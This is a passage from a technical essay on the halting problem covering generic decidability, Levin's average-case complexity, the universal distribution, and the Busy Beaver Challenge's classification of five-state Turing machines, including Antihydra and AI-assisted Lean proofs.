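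Astor proposes several ways to make generic decidability independent of the encoding. The strictest requires one algorithm that is never wrong and answers on a set of intrinsic density one. The weakest requires only that every recoding of the problem have a generic algorithm, which may differ between recodings.

Rice's theorem still holds in full even under the weakest definition. No property of what programs compute is generically decidable in this sense unless all programs have it or none do. The proof again uses padding, recoding all programs so that padded copies of the first program take up a quarter of all numbers, copies of the second an eighth, and so on, with everything else in the remaining half. A generic algorithm would then decide the property for every program, as with Rybalov's clones.

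The halting problem is therefore not intrinsically generically decidable under any of Astor's definitions. One recoding makes it easy for almost all programs, as in the toy example, but another rules out any generic algorithm. The Hamkins–Miasnikov theorem thus depends on its encoding as well as on its convention about crashes.

Some undecidable problems meet these definitions. Logicians have constructed undecidable sets that a computer can list and whose complement is infinite but can't be split, meaning that every decidable set contains either finitely many members of the complement or all but finitely many. If we sort the complement's members by their remainder after division by 100, all but finitely many must have the same remainder, so the complement has density at most 1/100. Larger divisors give smaller bounds, so its density is zero. Because a recoding can't make the complement splittable,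 its intrinsic density is also zero. An algorithm that answers "yes" whenever a number appears on the list therefore meets even the strictest definition. However, logicians built the set specifically to have this property, and it has nothing to do with what programs compute.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A recoding can defeat every generic algorithm and still allow a coarse one. This is true of the language in which Calude and Desfontaines gave each program a fixed share of all numbers. Given a number n, a coarse algorithm can find the program that n encodes, run it for n steps, and answer "halts" if it has stopped and "never halts" if not.

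If program 3 takes a million steps to halt, this algorithm can be wrong only about copies of it numbered below a million. It makes finitely many mistakes about each program, and together these mistakes have density zero. Jockusch and Schupp spread out information in the same way to show that a problem can have a coarse solution without a generic one.

Their more elaborate example in the other direction divides the numbers into blocks (odd numbers, odd multiples of 2, odd multiples of 4 and so on) and uses each block to rule out one possible coarse algorithm. In each block, they leave the answers for a finite stretch of numbers undecided and settle the numbers beyond it one by one. If the algorithm eventually answers for the whole stretch, they make its answers wrong for all the undecided numbers there, which are at least half of the block up to that point. Then they leave a longer stretch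 undecided and repeat the process.

An algorithm that always answers is therefore wrong on at least half of its block at infinitely many sizes, so it can't be a coarse solution. If an algorithm gets stuck, only one finite stretch of its block stays undecided forever. Following the construction therefore gives correct answers for all but finitely many numbers in each block, which yields a generic solution.

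The two kinds of solution also have different uses. Igusa (2014) notes in *The generic degrees of density-1 sets* that generic computation is motivated by algorithms that run faster in practice than they should, not by ones that take shortcuts and are occasionally inaccurate.

### What would make an encoding natural?

The two measures for lambda terms give opposite answers, though neither refers to which terms halt. One leaves out variables and the other counts every symbol in a standard notation. The objection that only natural encodings matter therefore doesn't rule them out. It is a good reason to ignore the toy example that numbers programs by cubes, because we had to pick out some easy programs first and then arrange the numbers around them. Astor also concedes that the recodings are usually "highly artificial".

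A computer needs about ten bits to store a reference to one of 1,000 lambdas. The reference has size zero in the measure of David and colleagues, and size 1 to 1,000 in the unary form of de Bruijn's notation. The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the number of lambdas, and neither theorem covers a measure that grows this way.

Another possible test is whether a result still holds after changes that specialists regard as harmless. As Astor points out, when Kapovich and colleagues introduced generic-case complexity, they assigned a group problem to a complexity class only if it belonged there for every choice of the group's generators. This is much less demanding than requiring a result to hold under every recoding, and the condition that defines optimal languages is a similar compromise. The result about strong normalization of combinators passes a test of this kind, because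 Bendkowski and colleagues proved it for every finite set of basic combinators that can express all computable functions. The corresponding result for lambda terms fails once we change the size assigned to a variable.

Neither measure makes typical terms resemble programs that people write. David and colleagues acknowledge that random terms under their measure, unlike natural programs, never contain three or more functions side by side. Under the other measure, almost every large term contains every small closed term, including Ω and every other small infinite loop.

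When developers test compilers for functional languages on randomly generated programs, though, the relevant encoding is the one the generator uses. If it draws uniformly from the closed terms of a given size under the first measure, nearly all its large programs will stop in any order of evaluation, and if it uses the second, nearly all will contain Ω. The corresponding theorem therefore describes the actual test cases. Programmers don't choose their programs uniformly from all terms of a given size, so neither theorem describes ordinary code in this way.

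## Halting within a time limit: average-case complexity

The results so far are about programs that may run for any length of time. A real system has limited time, and we can decide whether a program halts within a fixed time limit by running it until the limit. The remaining question is how much computation this decision needs, which may be small for most programs even if it is very large for some.

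An instance of the bounded halting problem consists of a program, an input and a time limit t, and the problem is to decide whether the program stops on that input within t steps. If we write t as an ordinary number, a limit of 31 digits can require 10³⁰ steps. Complexity theorists therefore write t as a row of t marks, so that the instance is at least t symbols long. For an ordinary program, we can then find the answer in time polynomial in the length of the instance.

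The hard version uses nondeterministic machines, whose tables may list several instructions for the same state and symbol. The problem is to decide whether some series of choices leads to the halt state within t steps. With two options at every step, a limit of 100 steps allows about 10³⁰ runs, but a "yes" is easy to check by following one successful run. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that we can check in polynomial time.

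Bounded halting is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. To translate an instance x of another NP problem, we take a machine that chooses a possible proof for x and halts only if the proof is correct, and we set a time limit long enough for the check. Most complexity theorists believe that bounded halting has no polynomial-time algorithm, but an algorithm could still be fast on most instances.

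### What counts as fast on average

Average-case complexity measures the average time an algorithm takes on random inputs. It doesn't work for undecidable problems, where an algorithm that never answers wrongly or says "don't know" must run forever on some input. One infinite running time makes the mean infinite, however rare the input. The crash algorithm for one-way Turing machines takes at most n steps, so its mean running time is finite, but only because it may answer "don't know".

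The plain mean is a poor measure even for decidable problems, because a change of machine can turn it from linear to exponential while the problem stays strongly generically easy. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every n-bit input except one, which takes 2ⁿ steps. That input has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds only one step to the mean, which is about n + 1. Moving the algorithm to another kind of Turing machine can square every running time. The exceptional input then takes 4ⁿ steps, which adds 2ⁿ to the mean, and the others take n². For n = 100, the mean is about 10³⁰ steps, although a billion random inputs would almost certainly all finish within 10,000 steps.

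The median would not change much in this example, but it ignores how long the slower half of inputs take. In *Average-Case Complexity* (2008), Bogdanov and Trevisan consider an algorithm that is fast on two thirds of inputs and takes exponential time on the rest. Its median time is polynomial, yet hardly anyone would call it efficient. The mean can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an insecure code look secure. Adi Shamir pointed out in 1979 that a code is insecure if an attacker can break it quickly for most keys, even if the remaining keys take so long that the mean time is enormous.

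Leonid Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986) introduced a better definition, which is now standard. Under this definition, an algorithm is polynomial on average if some fixed root of its running time has a small mean. In the version that treats each input size separately, the mean of tᵋ must be at most a constant times n for some constant ε > 0, where t is the running time on a random input of size n. In the example, we can take ε = ½. The square root of the running time is n on most inputs and 2ⁿ on the exceptional one, so its mean is again about n + 1. If another change of machine squares the times again, we can use ε = ¼.

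Bogdanov and Trevisan show that this definition is equivalent to a trade-off between time and failures. For any tolerance δ, we can stop the algorithm after a number of steps polynomial in n/δ and leave at most a fraction δ of inputs unanswered. In the example, at most a fraction (n + 1)/√T of inputs can take T steps or more, so a limit of ((n + 1)/δ)² steps is always enough. By this bound, reducing the fraction of unanswered inputs tenfold requires at most a hundredfold increase in time. By contrast, a generic algorithm fails less often as inputs get larger, but at any given size more time may not help at all.

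A problem can be strongly generically easy without being easy on average. Suppose a share 2^(−√n) of inputs takes 2ⁿ steps and the rest are fast. This share shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, but it adds 2^(εn − √n) to the mean of tᵋ, where t is the running time, and this term eventually grows exponentially for every ε > 0. With ε = 0.01, the term exceeds 1 only when n > 10,000, where fewer than one in 10³⁰ inputs are slow. Gurevich (1991) remarks in *Average Case Completeness* that algorithms that almost always run in polynomial time are often slow in Levin's sense.

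An algorithm can be polynomial on average without being fast on a generic set if we average over all sizes at once. Gilman and colleagues give each n-bit string a weight of 2^(−2n−1) and consider an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on each. Long strings have so little weight that the algorithm counts as polynomial on average, although it is slow at every size. If we average at each size separately, every algorithm that is polynomial on average is also fast on a generic set.

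### Why random instances of bounded halting are hard

Levin also looked for a problem that is hard on average if any problem in NP is. Bounded halting is one, provided we choose its random instances suitably. In Goldreich, in *Notes on Levin’s Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, the weight of an instance with machine M, input x and time limit t is proportional to

1/(|M|² · 2^|M|) × 1/(|x|² · 2^|x|) × 1/t²,

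where |M| and |x| are lengths in bits. This amounts to choosing each length with a probability proportional to one over its square, and then choosing the bits by tossing a coin.

The machine's factor in this formula does not depend on the input or the time limit. If every string of bits encodes some machine, then a machine with a 20-bit description has about one part in 690 million of the weight at every input length and time limit. Interpreters in an optimal language make up a fixed share of programs for the same reason, as do the clones of a normalized Turing machine.

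Suppose M solves some NP problem that is hard on uniformly random inputs. If an algorithm for bounded halting fails on a fraction δ of the weight at a given input length and time limit, it fails on at most a fraction 690 million × δ of M's instances at that length and limit. A δ of one in 100 billion is therefore small enough to solve 99 per cent of them. Levin's trade-off can achieve this δ, but it multiplies the running time by a very large fixed factor. An algorithm that solved bounded halting in polynomial time on average would therefore also solve M's problem in polynomial time on average.

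The argument needs an extra step if the problem's inputs are not uniformly random. For example, they might be 100-bit strings in which every bit appears twice in a row. These 2⁵⁰ strings make up only about one in 10¹⁵ of all 100-bit strings, so an algorithm for bounded halting could fail on all of them and still do very well on average. The extra step is to compress each string to 50 bits by dropping the duplicates, and to use a new machine that restores them before it runs M. The compressed strings are uniformly random, so the average gives them their proper weight.

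Goldreich gives a compression method that works for any distribution whose cumulative probabilities we can compute in polynomial time. We list the strings in dictionary order and divide the line from 0 to 1 among them, giving each string an interval as long as its probability. To encode a string, we choose a point in its interval that we can write in few binary digits. In one of Goldreich's examples, the string 1011 has the interval from 0.5 to about 0.684, which contains 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. We drop the final 1, which we can restore when decoding, and add a 1 in front to show that the string is compressed, so the code is 110. A string with probability p gets a code of at most log₂(1/p) + 1 bits. The code's probability under coin tossing is therefore at most a constant factor smaller than the string's probability under the original distribution.

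Bounded halting is complete for average-case NP. If it has an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on average, so does every NP problem with a polynomial-time computable distribution. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin extended the result to all distributions that an efficient program can sample. Goldreich argues that these cover the instances that arise in practice, since some efficient process presumably generates those instances. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) proves a similar completeness theorem for smoothed analysis, the method that Spielman and Teng applied to the simplex algorithm.

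Gurevich proved that a bounded version of Post's tile puzzle, deciding whether a solution with at most n tiles exists, is also complete. The number of tiles in the set and the length of each word have the same kind of weighting as before, so small sets with short words keep a fixed share of the weight for every n. The prefix test, which settled nearly all of Post's puzzles when the words were long, is inconclusive on a fixed share of the bounded puzzles.

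### Completeness does not make every random problem hard

Many NP-complete problems are easy on their usual random instances. One is deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points share a colour. Gurevich reports that a simple search takes about 197 steps on average on uniformly random graphs, whatever their size. Nearly every large random graph contains four points that are all joined to one another, so three colours are not enough.

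Another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Any three variables have eight such conditions, one for each combination of "true" and "false", and no assignment meets all eight. Gilman and colleagues search the list for the eight conditions on the first three variables and answer "no" if they are all there. With the variables numbered in binary and all lists of a given length equally likely, this settles a strongly generic set of instances, because these short conditions keep appearing at a fixed rate in long lists. A similar fixed rate keeps hard machines in the sample for bounded halting, but in 3-SAT it produces an obvious contradiction.

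Gurevich also found a general obstacle to proving that problems with uniformly random instances are complete. He calls a distribution flat if every instance of size n has a probability below 2^(−nᵋ) for some constant ε > 0. Random graphs usually have flat distributions, but bounded halting does not, because an instance with a short machine, a short input and a long row of time marks is large but still fairly likely. He proved that an NP problem with a flat distribution cannot be complete under ordinary reductions unless nondeterminism gives no advantage in exponential time, which most theorists doubt. Randomized reductions avoid this obstacle, and Levin and Ramarathnam Venkatesan used one to prove that a graph-colouring problem with a flat distribution is complete.

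Completeness is also a conditional result, showing that bounded halting is hard on average if some NP problem is. Complexity theorists have not been able to prove that such a problem exists, even assuming that NP contains problems that are hard in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a large family of standard reductions cannot derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness for NP-complete problems unless another widely held conjecture is false. Levin compared random NP problems to fair games between someone who supplies questions and someone who answers them, both restricted to polynomial time. Worst-case problems are less balanced because finding their hard instances may take far longer than polynomial time.

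### Completeness for strongly generic algorithms

Miasnikov and Ushakov proved the corresponding theorem for strongly generic algorithms. They fix one universal nondeterministic machine, which can run any other machine whose description comes at the start of its input. An instance is a string of n bits made up of a row of 1s, a 0, and then the input w. The time limit is also n. Every length of w from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, as is every string of a given length. The inputs that start with a given short machine description therefore again have a nearly constant share of the total probability as n grows.

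They prove that if some algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time on a strongly generic set, then every NP problem with a distribution of Goldreich's kind has such an algorithm too. The proof uses the same compression as before, and translating an instance may reduce its weight by a polynomial factor.

This loss is why the theorem is about strongly generic sets. If the factor is n³, an algorithm that fails on a share 1/n² of bounded halting instances could fail on all the translated ones, so we could conclude nothing about the original problem from its success. If its failure share is 2^(−√n), it fails on a share of at most n³ · 2^(−√n) of the original instances, which is less than one in 10¹⁸ at n = 10,000.

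Miasnikov and Ushakov left open whether every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time on a strongly generic set. If so, they write, NP-complete problems are "for all practical reasons" rather easy. That conclusion seems too strong. 3-SAT already has such an algorithm under the encoding of Gilman and colleagues, but it works by searching for eight particular conditions that together form a contradiction, so it doesn't help with formulas that lack them. People who use 3-SAT to check a circuit design rarely write formulas with such an obvious contradiction.

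### A distribution that favours simple inputs

The distributions used so far give all strings of the same length the same weight, or are at least easy to compute. The universal distribution gives a string x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, measured with self-delimiting programs so that the weights add up to at most one. We can think of it as the distribution of a computer's output when we write the program by tossing a coin. If some 50-bit program prints a million zeros, that string has a weight of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A typical string of a million bits has a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000).

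Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that if an algorithm halts on all inputs, its average running time under the universal distribution is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time at every input length. The constant depends on the algorithm but not on the length.

They illustrate this with Quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item, dividing the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating the process on both parts. If it always chooses the first item, it needs about 25 million comparisons for a random list of a million items, but about 500 billion if the list is already sorted. Random lists are almost never sorted, but the universal distribution gives sorted lists a large weight because they are simple to describe. Sorted lists are also common in practice, so programmers often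 use randomized versions of Quicksort or other methods.

The proof for an arbitrary algorithm A uses the fact that "the slowest input of length n" is itself a short description.

1. Let T(n) be the longest time A takes on any n-bit input, and let a(n) be the total universal weight of all n-bit strings.
2. Define a new distribution P that gives the whole weight a(n) to the first n-bit string on which A takes T(n) steps, and nothing to the other n-bit strings.
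3. A fixed program can find that string by running A on all 2ⁿ inputs, since A always halts. It can also approximate a(n) from below by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of their outputs. So a fixed program can approximate P from below.
4. The universal distribution gives every string at least 1/c times its weight under any distribution that a program can approximate in this way. The constant c is about 2 to the length of that program. The slowest string therefore has a universal weight of at least a(n)/c.
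5. Among n-bit strings, that is a share of at least 1/c. The average running time is therefore at least T(n)/c, and it can't be more than T(n).

Step 4 follows from the compression method used for bounded halting. A string with probability p under P has a code of about log₂(1/p) bits, which we can decode using a program for P. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of the code plus the length of the program, plus a constant.

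A similar argument applies to wrong answers. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that if a polynomial-time algorithm for a decidable problem errs on at most 1/n³ of the universal weight at each length n, it errs on only finitely many inputs. Its first error at each length would have a description of little more than log₂ n bits, so the weight of that error alone would exceed the limit. A polynomial-time algorithm for bounded halting with so few errors under this distribution is therefore right on all but finitely many instances. The proof doesn't extend to the unbounded halting problem, because finding the errors would require knowing the right answers.

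### What follows for processes that favour simplicity

If a process produces objects with roughly these weights, we cannot dismiss the worst cases as rare at large sizes. Each size has a worst case with a short description, so its share of the weight does not shrink as the objects grow. Neural network training might be such a process if it favours simple functions.

The share may be extremely small, though. If the program in step 3 has 100 bits, the theorem guarantees the slowest input only about one part in 10³⁰ of the weight at its length. With that share, an algorithm whose worst-case time is 2ⁿ still takes at least about 2⁹⁰⁰ steps on average at n = 1,000. For Quicksort, the same share would give a bound above the usual average only for lists of more than 10³² items. A program that produces a sorted list can be much shorter than one that searches through all inputs, so the true share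 of sorted lists is probably far larger, but the general theorem doesn't show this.

Algorithms generate many real inputs, and the universal distribution gives each input at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any such generator gives it. Li and Vitanyi therefore consider the universal distribution a better guide than the uniform distribution when we know nothing else about the source. An algorithm that is fast on average under the universal distribution is fast on average under every computable distribution, but one that is slow under the universal distribution may still be fast under a particular computable one. Quicksort, for example, is fast under the uniform distribution, which is computable.

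We also cannot compute the universal distribution. Gurevich notes that no distribution computable in polynomial time gives every string at least as much weight as the universal distribution does, even if we allow a polynomial factor. Researchers have tried to estimate it by running many small programs and counting their outputs, but *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) objects that the machine must be optimal, not just universal. If a universal machine doubled the length of every program, as SpaciousC++ does, a weight of one in a million would become one in a trillion.

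A real process also has limited time, but the search in step 3 runs A on 2ⁿ inputs. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) therefore counts only programs that print their string quickly. Under an assumption about the hardness of certain problems, the paper shows that an efficient program can sample from the resulting distribution, and that this distribution gives enough weight to every string that any other efficient sampler produces. An input on which A is slow, and which only an exhaustive search can find, may have very little weight in this distribution.

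They also worked out how slow such inputs can be. If a problem is easy on average under every distribution that an efficient program can sample, then the time needed to solve it on an input x is at most exponential in the difference between two lengths, apart from a polynomial factor (*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2022). These are the lengths of the shortest program that prints x quickly and the shortest program that prints x at all. The survey also gives a version that needs no unproved assumption, in which the programs may use random bits.

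The gap is small for a row of zeros, which a short program prints quickly, and for a typical random string, which has no short program, fast or slow. Both inputs can therefore be solved in polynomial time. The inputs that can take longer have a short program, but no comparably short program that prints them quickly.

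## Every five-state Turing machine, classified

Mathematicians have determined, for every Turing machine with five states, two symbols and a two-way tape, whether it halts when it starts on a blank tape. This result covers every machine in a large but finite set, while most of the results so far describe what happens to a share of programs as the programs get larger.

The classification began as a search for the busy beaver value BB(5). BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting. Tibor Radó posed the problem of finding these values in 1962, and by 1983 mathematicians had the first four: 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is the maximum, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps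 never halts. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had established BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022, proved in 2024 that BB(5) = 47,176,870. Most of its contributors had no academic affiliation. A contributor known as mxdys wrote the final proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof for human readers.

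Machine checking matters in a proof with millions of cases. In Brady's 1983 proof for four states, he inspected the printed histories of the last group of machines and reported that it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof confirms BB(4) without such inspection. In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean, another proof checker, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). The translation initially lacked proofs for two machines, but these followed within two weeks.

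### From 16.7 trillion tables to 181 million machines

A five-state table has ten entries. Each can hold one of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions and five next states) or stay blank, and the machine halts when it reaches a blank entry. That makes 21¹⁰ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The collaboration avoided most of them with a method that Brady had introduced in the 1960s, which fills in a table only as the machine needs it:

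1. Start with an empty table. The machine begins in state A on a 0, so it needs that entry first.
2. Make one copy of the table for each instruction that could go there. A new state must always take the next unused letter, and the first move must be to the right, since a machine that starts to the left has a mirror image that starts to the right. This leaves four copies.
3. Run each copy. If it reaches another blank entry, record it as a machine that halts, and repeat step 2 for that entry. If it never halts, the remaining blanks can't matter, and this branch ends.

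Two of the first four copies stay in state A and move right over blank cells forever. Their other nine entries have no effect, so each copy represents 21⁹ tables, or about 794 billion. With their mirror images, these two machines account for 19 per cent of all five-state tables. A machine that uses every entry but one represents only 1,008 tables, because there are 21 ways to fill the unused entry, 24 ways to rename the four states other than A, and two choices of direction. The census counts each machine once, however many tables it represents.

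The census contains 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 (27 per cent) halt and 133,005,895 do not. It omits tables with no blank entry, which cannot halt. It also leaves out the copies that dominate density results, because renaming a machine's states or adding unused ones, as in Rybalov's clones, does not make a new machine. The share of all tables that halt may be quite different from 27 per cent.

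### Loops

The collaboration calls an algorithm a decider if it always stops, outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and is right whenever it gives one of the first two answers. The Coq proof applies several deciders in turn. The table groups the machines by the method that showed whether they halt.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
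| Tracking short stretches of tape around the head | 6,005,142 |
| Treating repeated blocks as endlessly repeatable | 6,577 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine with a similar proof | 24 |
| Finite automata | 23 |
| Finite automata with weights | 17 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The simplest loop is a machine that returns to an earlier state, head position and tape. About six in seven of the loops that the proof detected are of another kind, in which the machine repeats a pattern while moving along the tape. No complete situation ever recurs, so a decider needs a different test. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe one:

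1. Note each time the head reaches a cell further to the right than ever before. All cells beyond it are still 0.
2. Take two such moments at which the machine is in the same state, and find how far back to the left the head went between them.
3. Compare that much tape to the left of the head at both moments. If it matches, the machine will do after the second moment exactly what it did after the first, only further to the right. It will then reach a third such moment, and so on without end.

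The same test works on the left. The Coq proof uses a variant that compares only the states, the symbols read and the head positions.

With a limit of 130 steps, these tests settle 96.7 per cent of the census. All but 12,459 of the 48 million halting machines stop within that limit, although the slowest takes more than 47 million steps.

### Sets that a machine cannot leave

Many machines run forever without settling into a loop. Some count upwards in binary, for example, and others sweep back and forth across an ever wider pattern. To prove that such a machine never halts, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that the machine starts in, cannot leave, and cannot halt in. The set may include configurations the machine never reaches, which makes it much easier to describe than the machine's exact history.

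The most successful of these deciders keeps only a local view, consisting of the state, the symbol under the head and the n symbols on either side. Suppose n = 3 and the machine is in state B on a 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right. If the machine then writes a 1, moves right and enters state C, the new view has 111 on the left, a 1 under the head, and 00 followed by an unknown symbol on the right. The decider tries every symbol that would complete a three-symbol string it has already recorded on the right. If it has recorded 000 and 001, it adds both possible views to its list and follows each.

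There are only 640 possible views for n = 3, so the list must eventually stop growing. If none of the views on it leads to a blank entry, the machine never halts. If one does, the answer is "unknown", because the machine may never reach that view.

With n = 1 there are only 40 possible views, yet this version settled 3.3 million machines that the first loop test had left undecided. Another version also records in each cell the last few states in which the machine visited it, and it settled nearly 900,000 more.

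Another decider abbreviates repeated blocks. For example, if 01 occurs at least three times in a row, it writes "three or more copies of 01". When the head meets such a group, the decider removes one copy and considers two cases, one with exactly two copies left and one with at least three. If this produces a finite list of descriptions, none of which leads to a halt, the machine runs forever. The lists for the machines it decided range from 42 to 143,181 descriptions.

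The remaining general methods use finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. We can write a machine's whole situation as a string by inserting the letter of its state at the head's position, as in 01A10. The aim is to find an automaton that accepts every situation from which the machine eventually halts, but rejects the starting one. It must meet two conditions:

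1. It accepts every situation in which the machine is about to halt.
2. If it accepts the situation after a step, it also accepts the one before.

Working backwards from the halt shows that the automaton must accept every configuration that leads there. It rejects the starting configuration, so the machine never halts. Checking such an automaton is easy, but finding one can take weeks of computing. An ordinary finite automaton also can't compare the lengths of two arbitrarily long blocks, so for 17 machines that seem to require such comparisons, the collaboration used automata that keep running totals.

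Backward reasoning can be much quicker. In one machine that Blanchard, Deka and colleagues discuss, the first 10,000 steps look extremely complicated, but a short argument shows that it never halts. It could halt only in state C on a 0. The only instruction that leads to C moves left from state B, so just before halting the machine would have been in state B, one cell to the right of that 0. The only instruction that leads to B writes a 1 and moves right, so it would have left a 1 in the cell that must contain a 0. The machine therefore can't halt after its first few steps, and a short run shows that it doesn't halt during them. The final Coq proof doesn't include a decider for backward reasoning, because other methods settled the same machines.

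Some of the later successes depend on fitting the method to each machine. For each of the 6,577 machines with repeated blocks, the proof contains a block length and a threshold that contributors found by search. It also contains a ready-made automaton for each of the 40 machines settled by finite automata. These counts show that short proofs exist, but not how often the same settings would work on new machines. The loop and local-view deciders used a few fixed settings for almost all of their 181 million machines, so their success is better evidence that most machines in the census are easy.

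### Thirteen individual proofs

The deciders left thirteen machines unsettled. Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had already identified all thirteen in 2003. Most were among 43 machines that his program could not settle, and he had marked the others as easy to prove by hand.

One of them, Skelet #1, is an ordinary moving loop, but it begins to repeat only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition takes 8,468,569,863 steps. The loop test would recognise it in principle, but a computer simulating a billion steps a second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach the loop. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop by working out rules that let them skip long stretches of the run.

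Five of the others keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed linear relation and would halt if the relation failed. Another five run two binary counters and would halt if one overflowed at the wrong moment. The last machine to be solved was Skelet #17, which transforms a list of numbers by rules related to Gray code, a way of counting that changes only one binary digit at a time. Its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

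Skelet #10 counts using a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), where each number from 3 onwards is the sum of the two before it. Every positive whole number can be written in exactly one way as a sum of different Fibonacci numbers, no two of them neighbours in the sequence. For example, 17 is 13 + 3 + 1, written as 100101, with one digit each for 13, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The next number, 18, is 13 + 5, or 101000, so adding one can change several digits.

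The machine keeps one such counter on the left of the tape and another on the right, in slightly different notations. It halts only if they get out of step. Running it for longer can't settle the question, because they might always get out of step later. In outline, a proof has three parts:

1. Describe what the tape looks like when the counters are in step at any number m.
2. Follow the instructions from there, for every way in which the digits can carry, and show that the counters are next in step at m + 1 without a halt in between.
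3. Check that the machine reaches the first of these situations from a blank tape.

By induction, the machine then runs forever. Ligocki and Dan Briggs analysed it independently, and Maja Kądziołka formalised Ligocki's proof in Coq. The argument is not especially long, but it depends on noticing that the pattern of 0s and 1s is a Fibonacci counter.

### Six states and Antihydra

For six states, the same enumeration method gives about 33 billion machines. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,303 of them as unsettled, or about one in 25 million. Counting equivalent machines as one reduces the number to 608, down from 964 in early September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to the increasing use of AI solvers.

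GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, also produced Lean proofs for 22 machines with two states and five symbols. A separate check in Rocq confirmed all 22 in November, which left 37 unsettled, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

The best-known unsettled machine with six states is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. At certain moments its tape contains a row of a 1s, then a single 0, then a row of b 1s, and the head is at the right-hand end. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* derives what happens between one such moment and the next:

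1. If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
2. If b is odd and a is above zero, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
3. If b is odd and a is zero, the machine halts.

After 11 steps, Antihydra has a = 0 and b = 4. The next pairs are (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56) and (9, 86). Adding 4 to each b gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, where each number is one and a half times the one before, rounded down. Antihydra therefore halts if and only if, at some point in this sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

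The machine will almost certainly never halt. If odd and even numbers came up at random with equal probability, a would follow a random walk, and the same reasoning as for the walk on a one-way tape would give the probability r that a ever falls to one below its present value. Since a goes up by 2 instead of 1, the equation is r = ½ + ½r³, and the relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Researchers have followed the sequence for 2³⁸ terms, about 275 billion, and by then a was above 137 billion. The estimated chance that a ever returns to zero, halting the machine, is less than one in 10²⁸,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰.

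This is not a proof, because each number in the sequence determines the next, with no chance involved. Nobody knows how to show that even numbers keep turning up often enough. The question resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture, that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1 always leads to 1. It is also close to Kurt Mahler's long-standing problem about the fractional parts of multiples of powers of 3/2.

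At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved, despite that autumn's AI-assisted proofs for other machines. Google DeepMind has included it in a collection of conjectures stated in Lean. More than a dozen other six-state machines pose similar problems. For one of them, the same kind of estimate gives a 2/5 chance of halting, so we can't even guess confidently whether it halts.

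### Why the census does not settle the limit

Checking for loops and examining short stretches of tape settle all but 6,837 of the five-state machines, or about one in 26,500. Much of the mathematical interest lies in those remaining machines, which include the Fibonacci counter and the others that needed individual proofs. A method can therefore decide nearly every machine in the census and still be no help with the ones people most want to know about.

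The figures also give no evidence that hard machines become rarer with size. With four states, the same two kinds of test leave only two of 858,909 machines undecided, or about one in 430,000. The undecided share is about 16 times as large for five states, although the test settings were slightly different. Extrapolating from this increase would also be wrong, because for one-way tapes, the share that the crash algorithm leaves unanswered also rises at first but then falls towards zero.

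Classifying every machine with up to five states, or up to a hundred, gives no information about an asymptotic density, because the density is a limit as the number of states grows. The open question about two-way tapes also weights every table equally, whereas the census counts each machine once, whether it represents 1,008 tables or 794 billion. We could correct for this at five states by weighting each machine by its number of tables, but that would give only one term of an infinite sequence.

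A complete census of 25-state machines would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, because one of those machines halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. But both machines could belong to a negligible set, and an algorithm that fails only on such a set still decides halting for almost all machines.

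## C programs: termination provers and language models

Programmers usually write programs for a purpose, so their programs may be easier to analyse than random machines or lambda terms. Termination provers try to determine whether such a program stops on every input.

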